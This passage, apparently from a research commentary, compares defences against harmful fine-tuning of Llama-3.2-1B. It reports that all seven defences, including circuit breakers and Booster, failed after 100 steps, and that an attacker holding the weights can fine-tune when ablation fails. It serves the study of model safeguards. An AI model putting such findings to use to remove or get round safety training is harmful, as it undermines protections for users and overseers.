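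Harmful fine-tuning defeated every defence. After 100 steps on Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. Circuit breakers had the lowest score, 0.705. Four of the seven defences scored higher than the undefended model, including Booster (0.759), which was designed for this attack. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main comparison because it barely distinguishes the defences and because they regard it as a separate threat. That is reasonable for ranking defences against ablation, but an attacker who has the weights and fails with ablation can fine-tune the model instead.
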